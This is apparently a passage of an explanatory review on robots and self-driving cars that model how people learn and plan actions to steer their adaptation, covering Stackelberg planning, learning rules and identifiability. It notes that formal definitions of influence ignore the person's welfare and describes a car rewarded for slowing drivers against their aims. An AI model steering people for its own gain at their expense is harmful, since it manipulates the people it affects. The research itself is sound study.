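# Agents that model how people learn and steer how they adapt

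## What does it mean for an agent to steer how a person adapts?

An agent influences, or steers, a person when it chooses actions because of how they will change what that person does. People learn from repeated interactions with the same machine and adjust their behavior. An agent that models this learning can plan for the adjustment and try to bring about one that suits its task. Most research on this is in human-robot interaction, which borrows heavily from game theory and machine learning.

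Suppose a self-driving car merges in front of the same commuter every morning. Versions of this example recur in the literature. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a car and a driver whose similar commutes bring them together daily, and *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for repeated lane merges. On the first morning the car edges over the line and the commuter brakes, a reaction that is over in seconds. She may then change her strategy to stop this happening again, closing the gap the next day before the car arrives. After some weeks she has also learned how the car behaves, such as whether it backs off when somebody holds firm. That knowledge outlasts any single strategy and leads her to new ones. If she has learned that the car backs off,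 she will probably push ahead of it at a junction where the two have never met.

People who live alongside driverless cars seem to form such views. *It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and Lee, 2025) reports interviews with residents of US cities where the cars operate. Many had become more cautious around the cars or let them pass, while others took advantage of the cars by cutting them off or slowing them down.

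### Rewards, policies and hidden states

Engineers describe an encounter like this one as a decision process. In the merge, the state *s* at each moment is the positions, speeds and headings of both vehicles. The car takes an action $a_R$ (steering and acceleration), the driver takes an action $a_H$, and the two actions together produce the next state. A reward function gives each state a number. The car's reward $r_R$ might rise with the distance it covers and fall steeply if it hits something. The driver has a reward function too, $r_H$, but nobody wrote it down, so engineers have to guess what she is trying to achieve through her choices.

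A policy, written π, is a rule that turns what an agent has observed so far into its next action. Planning means looking for the actions or policy with the highest expected total reward over some horizon, the number of steps that count toward that total. If the car's horizon ends when the merge is complete, its objective doesn't depend on what the commuter does tomorrow.

When an agent can see the whole state, the problem is a Markov decision process. The car cannot, because its sensors pick up the commuter's speed but not her plan. Its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent keeps a probability for each possible value of the hidden part and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Roboticists call this set of probabilities a belief. Suppose a defensive driver would brake nine times in ten when the car edges over, and an aggressive driver once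 in ten. If the car began with even odds between the two, one tap of the brakes moves the odds to nine to one that she is defensive. The car's belief about the driver is easy to confuse with the driver's belief about the car, and both matter in what follows.

Two hidden quantities recur. The latent strategy *z* is the plan or style that governs the person's actions for now, such as aggressive or defensive driving. The response rule φ changes more slowly and determines how the person moves from one strategy to the next. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, connect them in three lines:

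$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$
$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$
$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

The top line is the commuter's reaction, given the traffic and her current strategy. The middle line updates her strategy, and the bottom line updates what she has learned. The car's action $a_R$ enters both updates, so what the car does this morning can change how she drives when they meet later.

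Researchers differ on how quickly they let *z* change. Xie and colleagues hold it constant during an encounter and let it change only between encounters. In Mun and colleagues' model, *z* is the driver's momentary weighting of progress against safety and can change within a single merge, while φ changes gradually over many merges. Their φ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how the driver sees the car, from assertive at 0 to defensive at 1. In their model, a driver who thinks the car is defensive gives more weight to progress and drives more aggressively.

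### A definition that leaves out the person's welfare

Sagheb and colleagues also define influence formally, relative to a baseline policy for the robot and one for the human. A new robot policy is influential if it earns the robot a higher expected total reward than the robot's baseline did and the human responds by following a different policy from their own baseline. The definition applies only where the robot's reward depends on what the person does and the person is willing to change.

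Sagheb and colleagues include the reward condition because, they argue, not every departure from normal behaviour is meaningful. Other researchers have measured influence by how far a person departs from normal behaviour, or by whether the behaviour changes when the robot is removed. The reward condition excludes changes that don't benefit the robot, including some harmful ones. If clumsy merging makes commuters more reckless and the car gains nothing from it, the car has changed them for the worse without influencing them in this sense.

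Neither condition includes the person's welfare. The surrounding model gives the driver a reward function, but the definition doesn't use it. The definition therefore covers a car that slows a speeding driver to a safe pace and a robot tutor that does better when its pupil does, but also a car that gains at the driver's expense. In one of their experiments, Sagheb and colleagues rewarded the car for slowing participants down, while the participants earned points for making progress along the road. Both teaching and exploitation can satisfy the definition, so distinguishing them ethically requires a separate criterion.

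The word "policy" is also used loosely, so that any change in what a person does usually counts as influence, however long it lasts. On a strict reading, a commuter who always brakes when a car cuts in, and otherwise keeps her speed, is following one policy throughout. A car that cuts in changes her action but not her policy, so making her brake would not count as influence. But Sagheb and colleagues open with the example of a car that nudges into a lane so that drivers yield, and they count earlier work on such reactions as work on influence.

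### What can change, and by what means

The loose usage covers many kinds of change, so it helps to ask what has changed in the person. Suppose that after a month the commuter leaves a wide gap every morning. She may have changed only her action, braking each time the car's nose appears. She may have adopted a strategy of hanging back at that junction. She may have come to believe that the car will come in whatever she does. She may have become more skilled at judging its speed, so that she can open a gap without losing time. Or her preferences may have shifted, so that she no longer cares much about being first through the junction.

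The car can't always distinguish these five cases. Sagheb and colleagues allow *z* to stand for a strategy, a willingness to adapt, or the person's own reward or preferences. The difference may not matter for predicting a few encounters, but it matters once circumstances change. One morning when the car yields can correct a driver's belief, and a skill she has learned stays with her on other roads. If her preferences have changed, she would use a different standard to judge whether the car has done her any good.

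Robots also influence people by means other than their actions. Sagheb and colleagues distinguish influence by action, where the robot chooses its behaviour to guide the person, from influence by design, which works through features such as the robot's appearance, posture or apparent gender. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, a Dutch field test, suggests that what drivers believe about a car can be enough to change how they drive. Its eighteen participants encountered an ordinary car and a "Wizard of Oz" car, which was presented as automated but was not. They accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the supposedly automated car and left less room after overtaking it. Positive information about how it behaved led to closer interactions than with the ordinary car.

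Company policy falls between the two. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to its product director Chris Ludwick in the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Ludwick said that cars that are too passive become disruptive. This driving style affects other drivers through the car's actions, but engineers choose it in advance for a whole fleet. A steering agent in the narrower sense predicts during the encounter what a particular driver will do if the agent moves over now.

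### The driver as a follower

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) is the starting point for that kind of planning in driving. Autonomous cars had traditionally predicted where other vehicles would go and then kept out of their way, which made them defensive and hard to interpret. Sadigh and colleagues had the car account for the effect of its own movements on what the other driver does.

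The full interaction between the car and the driver is a game in which each plans around the other without knowing the other's reward. Sadigh (2017), in the doctoral dissertation *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, which describes the method in detail, does not solve this game because the computation is prohibitive and people do not work out equilibria as they drive. Instead, the car plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Sadigh assumes that the driver can tell what the car is about to do over that stretch and chooses her best response. This makes the interaction a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as it can.

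Write $\mathbf{a}_R$ and $\mathbf{a}_H$ for the two sequences of actions over the horizon, $s^0$ for the starting state, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ for the total rewards. The driver's predicted reply to a plan is

$$\mathbf{a}_H^*(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_H} R_H(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, \mathbf{a}_H)$$

and the car chooses the plan that does best once it has allowed for that reply:

$$\mathbf{a}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_R} R_R\big(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, \mathbf{a}_H^*(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R)\big)$$

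The commuter's optimisation is nested inside the car's. In the morning merge, the car first computes how she would respond to each of its options. If it moved over, she would brake rather than crash, and if it waited, she would keep her speed. The car then compares the two outcomes by its own reward and moves over.

To search efficiently the car needs to know how its total reward changes as it adjusts its plan:

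$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{a}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{a}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{a}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{a}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{a}_R}$$

The last term is the direct effect of the car's driving on its reward. The product before it is the indirect effect through the driver, which is how much her actions affect the car's reward multiplied by how much the car's plan changes those actions. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle in effect sets that product to zero. Sadigh calculates how the driver's actions change with the plan by using the fact that the slope of her own reward is zero at her best reply. When the car's plan changes slightly, her best reply must shift by just enough to keep that slope at zero.

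All of this requires a reward function for the driver. The method learns one by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. The reward combined simple features for keeping to the lane and the road, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The recordings came from a single person in a driving simulator.

Ten licensed drivers then tried the result in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car was rewarded for driving fast and avoiding collisions. Sadigh added a term in the experimental conditions that also rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the human driver.

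| Effect added to the car's reward | What the car did | Result with real drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Human slows down | Merged in front | Lower squared speed than control, F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Human moves left or right | Blocked two lanes | Position shifted the intended way, F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Human crosses the junction first | Backed up slightly | More drivers went first, χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

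The manoeuvres came out of the optimisation without anyone programming them. The car can also affect people without an explicit instruction to do so. Sadigh and colleagues describe it merging in front of a driver simply to reach its own goal faster.

The test statistics leave little doubt that the drivers responded, but they don't measure how large the responses were. Real drivers moved in the intended direction but did not match the simulated driver, which follows the model exactly. Sadigh lists several limits: a simple simulator, one human driver at a time, a short planning horizon, and a model of people that would not work well in adversarial situations. The analysis also compared conditions but did not compare a driver's early encounters with later ones.

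That omission matches the model. The predicted reply $\mathbf{a}_H^*$ depends only on the starting state and the car's plan, not on *z* or φ. The modelled driver reacts but does not learn, so from the same starting state the car predicts the same reply to the same plan on the hundredth morning as on the first. In a later chapter, Sadigh lets the car estimate what sort of driver it has met, for instance by nudging towards her lane to see whether she is paying attention. Even there, the driver's reward stays "fixed regardless of the robot's actions", and she learns nothing about the car.

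The leader-follower model is still in use. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out the same nested problem. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a Stackelberg controller that also assumes a follower with several equally good replies will choose the one that suits the leader best. Mun and colleagues consider both the best-response driver and the fixed order of leader and follower unrealistic. Sagheb and colleagues found that influence planned this way fades as people get used to the car.

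The problem may not show up in a single merge, because a driver has little time to learn in a few seconds. But if the encounter repeats over many mornings, the plan that works best on the first day can work poorly over the month. Xie and colleagues give the example of a car that has to slow the traffic behind it near roadworks. If it stops suddenly, the driver behind slows at once, which the Stackelberg planner counts as a success, but she goes around the car the next time she sees it.

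## How can an agent represent the way a person learns?

In the leader-follower model, the commuter reacts to the car's plan but learns nothing from it. A car that plans over many mornings also needs to predict how each encounter will change her. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) do this in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* by treating human learning as a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time according to a rule.

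The state is the person's internal model, $\theta_H$: whatever she currently believes about the robot, the world or her own goals, and acts on. For the commuter it could be a single number, the probability that the car will yield. For someone steering a robot arm with hand gestures it could be several numbers that describe how strongly the arm responds and whether it drifts to one side. The rule is the learning dynamics, $f_L$, which turns experience into the next internal model:

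$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L(\theta_H^0,\; s^{0:t+1},\; a_H^{0:t})$$

Here $\theta_H^0$ is her initial beliefs, and the other two terms are the states she has seen and the actions she has taken. The robot's actions help determine those states, so it can change $\theta_H$ by changing what she observes, even though its actions do not appear in the formula. With an estimate of $f_L$, an engineer can add $\theta_H$ to the positions and speeds already in the state, and the robot can then plan for changes in the person's beliefs much as it plans for changes in traffic.

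An internal model of this kind has a stated meaning, unlike the latent strategies that Xie and colleagues learn from data. If $\theta_H$ is the commuter's estimate of how often the car yields, an engineer can compare it with how often the car does yield. Tian and colleagues argue that teaching someone the correct model requires an explicit $\theta_H$ like this one. They also let it change during an encounter.

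People's internal models can change even without feedback on whether they were right. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Using Machine Learning to Understand and Enhance Human Learning Capacity*, a project page on models of human learning, gives the analogy of two luggage screeners with identical training who then inspect different bags without feedback. In categorization experiments, seeing items without feedback was enough to shift people's category boundaries, so two such screeners could come to disagree about the same bag. A commuter may also learn just by watching the car deal with other drivers.

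### From beliefs to actions

Nobody can observe $\theta_H$ directly, so the model also needs a link between beliefs and behaviour. The usual choice is the Boltzmann or "noisily optimal" model, in which people choose better actions more often but not always:

$$\Pr(a_H \mid s;\theta_H) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_H(s,a_H;\theta_H)}}{\int e^{\beta Q_H(s,\tilde a;\theta_H)}\,d\tilde a}$$

$Q_H$ is the total reward the person expects, given her current beliefs, if she takes the action now and acts as well as she can afterwards. The number β sets how reliably she picks the action she thinks best. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks that action. Tian and colleagues leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

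Suppose that pushing ahead is worth 1 to the commuter if the car yields and −1 if it does not, and that hanging back is worth 0. If she thinks the car yields with probability *p*, the expected value of pushing ahead is 2*p* − 1. With β = 3, she pushes ahead half the time when *p* is 0.50, about 35% of the time when *p* is 0.40, and about 17% of the time when *p* is 0.24. Her beliefs affect how often she pushes ahead, so one morning's choice is weak evidence of what she believes.

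Tian and colleagues add two simplifications. The person reacts to the current state without anticipating what the robot might do next, and she plans as if her current estimate were correct, so she never tries something just to find out what happens. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the Boltzmann formula describes imperfect choice at one moment and does not itself model learning or exploration. A separate rule has to describe how the beliefs behind the choice change.

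### Two refusals and three forecasts

A commuter thinks there is a 50% chance that the car will yield, but it doesn't yield on the first two mornings. Her estimate for the third morning depends on how she learns.

A Bayesian learner holds several hypotheses and reweights them by how well each predicted what she saw. Say she starts at even odds between a car that yields 80% of the time and a car that yields 20% of the time. Two refusals have probability 0.2² = 0.04 under the first hypothesis and 0.8² = 0.64 under the second. The odds are now 16 to 1 that she is facing the stubborn car, and she expects it to yield with probability

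$$\tfrac{1}{17}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{16}{17}\times 0.2 \approx 0.24$$

An error-correcting learner keeps a single estimate *r* and moves it part of the way towards each outcome. Psychologists call this the delta rule:

$$r_{t} = r_{t-1} + \alpha\,(o_t - r_{t-1})$$

The outcome $o_t$ is 1 if the car yields and 0 if it refuses, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 falls to 0.40 after one refusal and to 0.32 after a second. Gradient learners extend this to internal models with many parts by nudging every part of $\theta_H$ in the direction that would have made the latest observation more probable.

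A threshold learner uses the same update but ignores small surprises. If she disregards errors below 0.45, the first refusal (an error of 0.5) lowers her estimate to 0.40. The second refusal produces an error of only 0.40, so her estimate doesn't change.

| Learner | After two refusals | If the car refuses again | If the car yields instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Error-correcting, α = 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
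| Threshold, ignores errors below 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The car's best next move therefore depends on how the commuter learns. If its goal is to get her estimate below 0.3, so that she leaves it a gap, it has already succeeded with the Bayesian and needs one more refusal with the error-correcting learner. More refusals would not change the threshold learner's estimate, and no mix of refusals and yields can bring it below 0.36. If the goal is instead for her to expect the car to yield more often than not, the threshold learner needs to see one yield, the error-correcting learner two, and the Bayesian three.

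The order of events also matters for the error-correcting learner, because recent events count for more. After one yield and one refusal, its estimate is 0.52 if the yield came last and 0.48 if the refusal did, while the Bayesian's estimate returns to 0.5 in either order. If she learns by error correction, a car facing her has a reason to yield later rather than earlier, since that leaves her with a higher estimate.

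### Which of these learners resembles a real person?

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compares models of how people learn, using data from three earlier experiments. In those experiments, students classified ships with help from an automated adviser whose accuracy changed without warning. After every decision, they estimated the probability that the adviser's next classification would be correct. Strickland and colleagues fitted each model separately to each of 240 participants.

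A "two-kernel" delta rule ranked first in seven of the eight experimental conditions and second in the other, because of a single participant with unusual answers. The model assumes a person keeps two running estimates, one slow and one fast. She relies on the slow one until the two differ by more than a threshold, which signals that something has changed, and then switches to the fast one. A single delta rule could not reproduce both the strong effect of the latest outcome and the slow drift over many trials.

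The two-kernel rule gives a steering agent another forecast. In one condition, the average slow rate was 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.31. A commuter with those values who started at 0.5 would still put the chance of yielding at 0.47 after two refusals, but at 0.14 after the third. The third refusal accounts for nearly all of the drop in her estimate, but almost none of the drop in the Bayesian's.

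The Bayesian learner did badly in this comparison, but the version that Strickland and colleagues tested assumed that the adviser's reliability never changed. It weighed old and new evidence equally, even though reliability mostly did change in the experiments. A Bayesian learner that allowed for change would give old evidence less weight and behave more like a delta-rule learner. Support for Bayesian learning is stronger when the hidden fact doesn't change. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, 151 participants watched beads drawn from one of two boxes and said which box they thought it was. Their estimates moved towards the right box as they saw more beads, and moved faster when the boxes differed more. Both patterns fit Bayesian updating, though the study is mainly about how people tend to depart from it by giving too little weight to what they believed beforehand.

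Bayesian models also imply that learning should slow down as evidence builds up, and people show signs of this. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) fitted one memory model to about seven million choices from 137 experiments. The model stores prediction errors, the differences between what its memory predicted and what came next, with a learning rate that depends on context. Its design doesn't require the rate to fall over time, but in the part of the model where the pattern was strongest, the rate fell over the course of a task in 15 of 17 experiments. Since a delta rule with a shrinking learning rate can behave much like a Bayesian learner, this suggests that the Bayesian and error-correcting accounts are more similar than they look in the worked example.

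Trust in machines shows a similar mixture. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* summarises three regularities: trust depends strongly on its level a moment earlier, changes more after failures than after successes, and stabilises with experience. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, pharmacists using an AI that checks pills changed their trust significantly more after its errors than after its correct advice. An ordinary delta rule produces some of this asymmetry, because someone who expects a machine to be right nine times in ten has a prediction error of 0.9 when it fails and only 0.1 when it succeeds. The model may still need a higher learning rate for bad news.

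### Do people really ignore small errors?

The main evidence for threshold learning comes from experiments in which people track a changing probability and report it after each observation. Gallistel and colleagues found that reports stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped. They proposed that people keep an estimate until it seems wrong, on the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". Unlike the threshold commuter above, their learner tests the whole run of evidence since her last change of mind. This matters for steering because repeated refusals would eventually convince her that her estimate was wrong, even if no single refusal was surprising enough to do so.

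Some of the flatness seems to come from how people report their estimates. In *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024), 60 people each made 2,000 estimates of the share of blue rings in a box. Some had to drag a slider to change their answer, while for others the slider followed the mouse. Some were told in advance that the contents might change. People who had to drag the slider and had no warning kept the same answer for about 40 trials on average, although two extreme participants inflate that figure. For people who had the warning and the slider that followed the mouse, the average was 5. Similarly, *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* reports that with an easy way to respond, 84% of changes came after a single observation, compared with 7% in the study by Gallistel and colleagues.

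So a person's belief may change while her answer stays the same. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people track events from trial to trial and separately decide when a new answer is worth the effort. On the road, this would be a commuter whose opinion of the car worsens every morning while she drives exactly as before, until one day she changes her route. Until then, her driving looks like that of a commuter who ignores small errors, but every refusal affects her opinion. A planner that modeled her as a threshold learner would wrongly treat those refusals as having no effect.

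Some people still seem to be threshold learners. Strickland and colleagues found a clear best-fitting model for 83% of participants. Among those people, depending on the condition, the "ain't broke" model fitted best for 9% to 37%, one of the two delta rules for 26% to 61%, and a model with no learning for 7% to 47%. A model of the average learner may therefore describe few of the individuals a robot meets. In *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, Schlegelmilch, Dinu and colleagues (2025) also saw signs of sudden rule discovery in people's choices and eye movements when a task had a systematic structure, and of gradual learning when people had to memorise items one by one.

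### Learning what pays

The learners so far form beliefs about the car. A reinforcement learner may hold no view of the car at all and learn only how well her own actions have paid. The simplest setting is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. After each choice she updates the value of the option she took:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a))$$

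This is the delta rule again, applied to rewards. It affects steering because a commuter who stops pushing ahead after being blocked a few times gets no further evidence about pushing ahead, so she might not find out even if the car started yielding every time.

Some theorists assume less about how a person learns. They assume only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average reward approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. Many learning rules satisfy this assumption, and it is convenient for proofs, but it is little help in predicting what she will do after only a few rounds.

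Reinforcement learning models have long been successful in psychology and neuroscience, but recent work has started to question what that success means. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) collected over 600,000 choices from 862 people on a four-option bandit task whose payoffs drifted. The best conventional reinforcement learning model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, where guessing would give 25%. A flexible neural network predicted 68.3%. To find out what the conventional model was missing, Eckstein and colleagues replaced parts of it with small networks. Letting the update rule take any shape barely helped (60.8%). Letting the values of the other options affect the update raised accuracy to 65.4%, and with a richer memory of past rewards and actions, the model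 matched the flexible network.

People in this study were also more likely to repeat a choice if its payoff had just risen, as though they expected the rise to continue. The conventional model implies the opposite, because a lower payoff in the past lowers the choice's running average. If drivers respond the same way, a car that has become slightly more accommodating could get a better response than one that had been that accommodating all along, but this is a guess based on a button-pressing task.

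Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questions whether people in such tasks do reinforcement learning at all. Participants in most of the seven datasets learned which of three responses was correct for each of two to six images. With few images, they avoided their past mistakes, but in four of the five datasets that included six images, they were about as likely to repeat an old mistake as to make a new one when there were six. A learner who lowers the value of failed actions should not do this. Collins explains the pattern with a fast working memory that holds only a few items and a slow habit process that makes a person more likely to repeat whatever they did, whether or not it succeeded. The habit process cannot learn anything useful alone, but combined with working memory it produces choices that look very much like reinforcement learning.

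### Learning the rule from data

With so many candidates, Tian and colleagues decline to choose one and instead fit $f_L$ to recordings of people learning, such as someone's first attempts to control an unfamiliar robot. They represent the rule with a neural network. Its weights appear below as ψ; the original paper uses φ, which has nothing to do with the response rule φ of Sagheb and colleagues. The aim is to find the weights, and the starting belief, that make the recorded actions most probable:

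$$\max_{\psi,\;\theta_H^0}\; \sum_{\text{recordings}}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \Pr(a_H^t \mid s^t;\theta_H^t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_H^{t+1} = f_L^{\psi}(\theta_H^0, s^{0:t+1}, a_H^{0:t})$$

The method runs a candidate learning rule forward over a recording of a person to get a sequence of beliefs. It then uses the Boltzmann model to estimate how likely someone with those beliefs would have been to act as this person did, and adjusts the rule to raise that likelihood.

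This is intractable in general. Every change in $\theta_H$ gives the person a new policy, so the computer would have to solve a planning problem for every time step of every recording, and solve them all again whenever the weights changed. With continuous actions, the integral in the Boltzmann formula is also hard to compute. The search also needs the slope of the likelihood with respect to $\theta_H$, so the computer would have to differentiate through the solution of each planning problem.

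Tian and colleagues get around this with a linear-quadratic approximation, a standard tool in control engineering. They assume that, in the person's mind, the next state is a linear function of the present state and her action, and that her reward falls with the square of her distance from the goal and the square of her effort:

$$s^{t+1} \approx A s^t + B a_H^t, \qquad r_H \approx -\,s^{\top} M s - a_H^{\top} N a_H$$

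The matrices *A* and *B* describe how she thinks the system moves, and *M* and *N* how much she minds error and effort. Depending on what she is learning, $\theta_H$ can be her picture of the physics (*A*, *B*), her preferences (*M*, *N*) or her goal. For such problems the long-run cost of being in state *s* is $s^{\top} V s$, where *V* solves a known equation, the Riccati equation:

$$V = M + A^{\top} V A - A^{\top} V B\,(N + B^{\top} V B)^{-1} B^{\top} V A$$

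The exponent in the Boltzmann formula is then quadratic in her action, so the integral has an exact answer and her policy is a bell curve around the best action:

$$a_H \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(-Ks,\; \tfrac{1}{2}(N + B^{\top} V B)^{-1}\right), \qquad K = (N + B^{\top} V B)^{-1} B^{\top} V A$$

A one-dimensional example shows how a person's beliefs affect her actions. She is steering an arm back to a target, each unit of command moves the arm *b* units, and she weighs distance from the target and effort equally. Her best command is 0.62 per unit of remaining distance if she believes *b* = 1, and 0.78 if she believes the arm responds half as strongly (*b* = 0.5). An observer who knows what she wants can therefore infer her belief about *b* from the size of her corrections.

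The learning rule is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. At each step it takes in the state, the person's action and the resulting state, and outputs her next $\theta_H$. To train it, Tian and colleagues calculate how *V* responds to small changes in $\theta_H$ by treating the Riccati equation as an implicit definition of *V*. Sadigh's planner used a similar method to find how a driver's best response changes with the car's plan.

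Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, whose true beliefs they knew. One task was to keep a lunar lander upright without knowing how strongly its engine turned it. The other was to guide a robot arm with a faulty motor that made it lag in one direction. Some simulated people were gradient learners, and others were threshold learners, who updated only when the gradient was large enough. The researchers collected 50 demonstrations for each task, using random robot actions to change the learners' beliefs in varied directions. As training raised the probability that the model assigned to the recorded actions, the network's error in predicting $\theta_H$ fell for both types of learner in both tasks.

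That is encouraging, because the training never used the true beliefs. But the simulated people had the quadratic rewards that the method assumes, and their objective was known. The test shows that the transformer can recover two quite different learning rules when the action model is right, but not what happens when it is wrong. Tian and colleagues warn that if a person is short-sighted, for example, the network will compensate by learning a distorted picture of her beliefs, which could lead the robot to influence her in unintended ways. They later fitted the model to recordings of twelve real people for a study in which a robot arm taught its operators, but they could not compare the model's estimates with those people's true beliefs.

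### When different learners act alike

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions (2022)* defines identifiability as whether unlimited data from a model would be enough to recover its parameters. If two parameter settings produce the same behaviour, more data will not help distinguish them.

In the one-dimensional arm example, a person who wrongly believes *b* = 0.5 issues the same command, 0.78 per unit of distance, as a person who correctly believes *b* = 1 but minds effort only 0.36 times as much. Under the Boltzmann model, the scatter around that command is also identical, so their actions match even though the first person needs teaching and the second is just willing to work harder. Observing them over time could distinguish them, since the mistaken person's corrections should shrink as she learns. When Tian and colleagues infer a person's beliefs about physics, they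 avoid this problem by assuming that they already know the person's reward.

The commuter example raises the same difficulty. If she expects the car to yield 24% of the time and chooses with β = 3, she pushes ahead on 17% of mornings. She would push ahead just as often if she expected 40% and either chose more consistently, with β just under 8, or minded being blocked about one and a half times as much. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents (2015)* handles this ambiguity by inferring preferences, false beliefs and biases together. A few actions often fit several explanations, and the method then reports a range of them. This reflects the uncertainty better than a single answer would, but it is harder to plan with.

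How much a learner reveals also depends on how she errs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that someone watching a no-regret learner can work out which action is best for her by predicting that it is her latest one. But no method can guarantee recovering how much she values the alternatives, because she may almost never choose them, whether they are slightly worse or terrible. A Boltzmann learner whose estimates converge on the truth reveals more, because she keeps choosing inferior actions at rates that depend on how good they are. Similarly, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning (2021)* finds that when people decide optimally, their choices identify how they weigh different mistakes only if they face enough uncertainty. If all drivers are sure that the car will stop, they all go, and an observer can't tell which of them are cautious.

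A wrong action model can cause large errors in the reward an observer infers. In simulations, *Human irrationality (2021)* compared an observer who knew how a person was irrational with one who always assumed Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. If a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she cannot see a large one further off, an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice may conclude that she has little interest in the large one. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that tiny errors in a model of human behaviour can in the worst case cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model is worthwhile.

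Well-chosen experiences can distinguish some kinds of learner. In the worked example, a third refusal distinguishes the threshold learner from the other two, and a yield distinguishes the Bayesian. Collins could distinguish habit from reinforcement learning only because the task varied how much people had to remember. A car could in principle run such tests, but seeing the commuter hang back once on the third morning favours the Bayesian model over the threshold model by only about 1.3 to 1.

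The practical limit is the amount of data available for each individual. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted networks of one to four units to individual animals and analyzed them as dynamical systems, treating the current preference as a position and its change after each outcome as a velocity. The networks outperformed more than 30 conventional models at predicting choices. On choices simulated with Bayesian and reinforcement learning models, they predicted as well as the models that had generated the choices. But they needed 500 to 3,000 trials per individual to outperform simpler models, and at one encounter per working day, even 500 trials would take about two years. Training a large network on many individuals, then using it to train a small one for each, reduced the requirement to 350 trials in one mouse task.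 A company with a fleet of cars could pool data in the same way if drivers resemble one another closely enough.

It is less certain whether a learning rule carries over from one setting to another. The transformer that Tian and colleagues use is specific to its task, and they expect it to fail on people unlike those in its training data. Binz and Schulz offer the best evidence that one model can cover many tasks. In simulation, their model reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, but they had fitted it to the same collection of experiments. It missed several effects that concern learning itself, including the benefit of practising one rule at a time. It did worst on language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. Drivers also bring plenty of outside knowledge to the road. In the experiment by Forsgren and colleagues, a few sentences of instruction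 changed how often people revised their estimates. A commuter who reads that the company has updated its software may therefore start to learn from the car at a different rate, and records of their encounters would not show why.

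## How do agents infer a partner's hidden strategy and shift it?

Fitting a learning rule to one commuter takes a lot of data, and the rule may not suit another. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem with LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), a method that needs no theory of how people learn. Over many encounters, the agent learns which events in one encounter predict how the next will go. It can then choose its actions partly for their effect on later encounters.

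### From the last encounter to a guess about the next

After each encounter, the agent has a record, τ, of its own states, actions and rewards. A neural network called the encoder, $\mathcal{E}$, converts this record into eight numbers that represent a guess at the partner's next strategy, *z*. The numbers have no labels such as "aggressive" or "defensive", and the agent cannot check the guess directly because it cannot observe the partner's strategy.

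Xie and colleagues therefore train the encoder indirectly. A driver's strategy affects what happens to the car: braking slows a driver who intends to follow, but not one who intends to overtake. A second network, the decoder $\mathcal{D}$, takes the guess together with the agent's state and action at each moment and predicts the next state and reward. Training adjusts both networks to make what actually happened as probable as possible:

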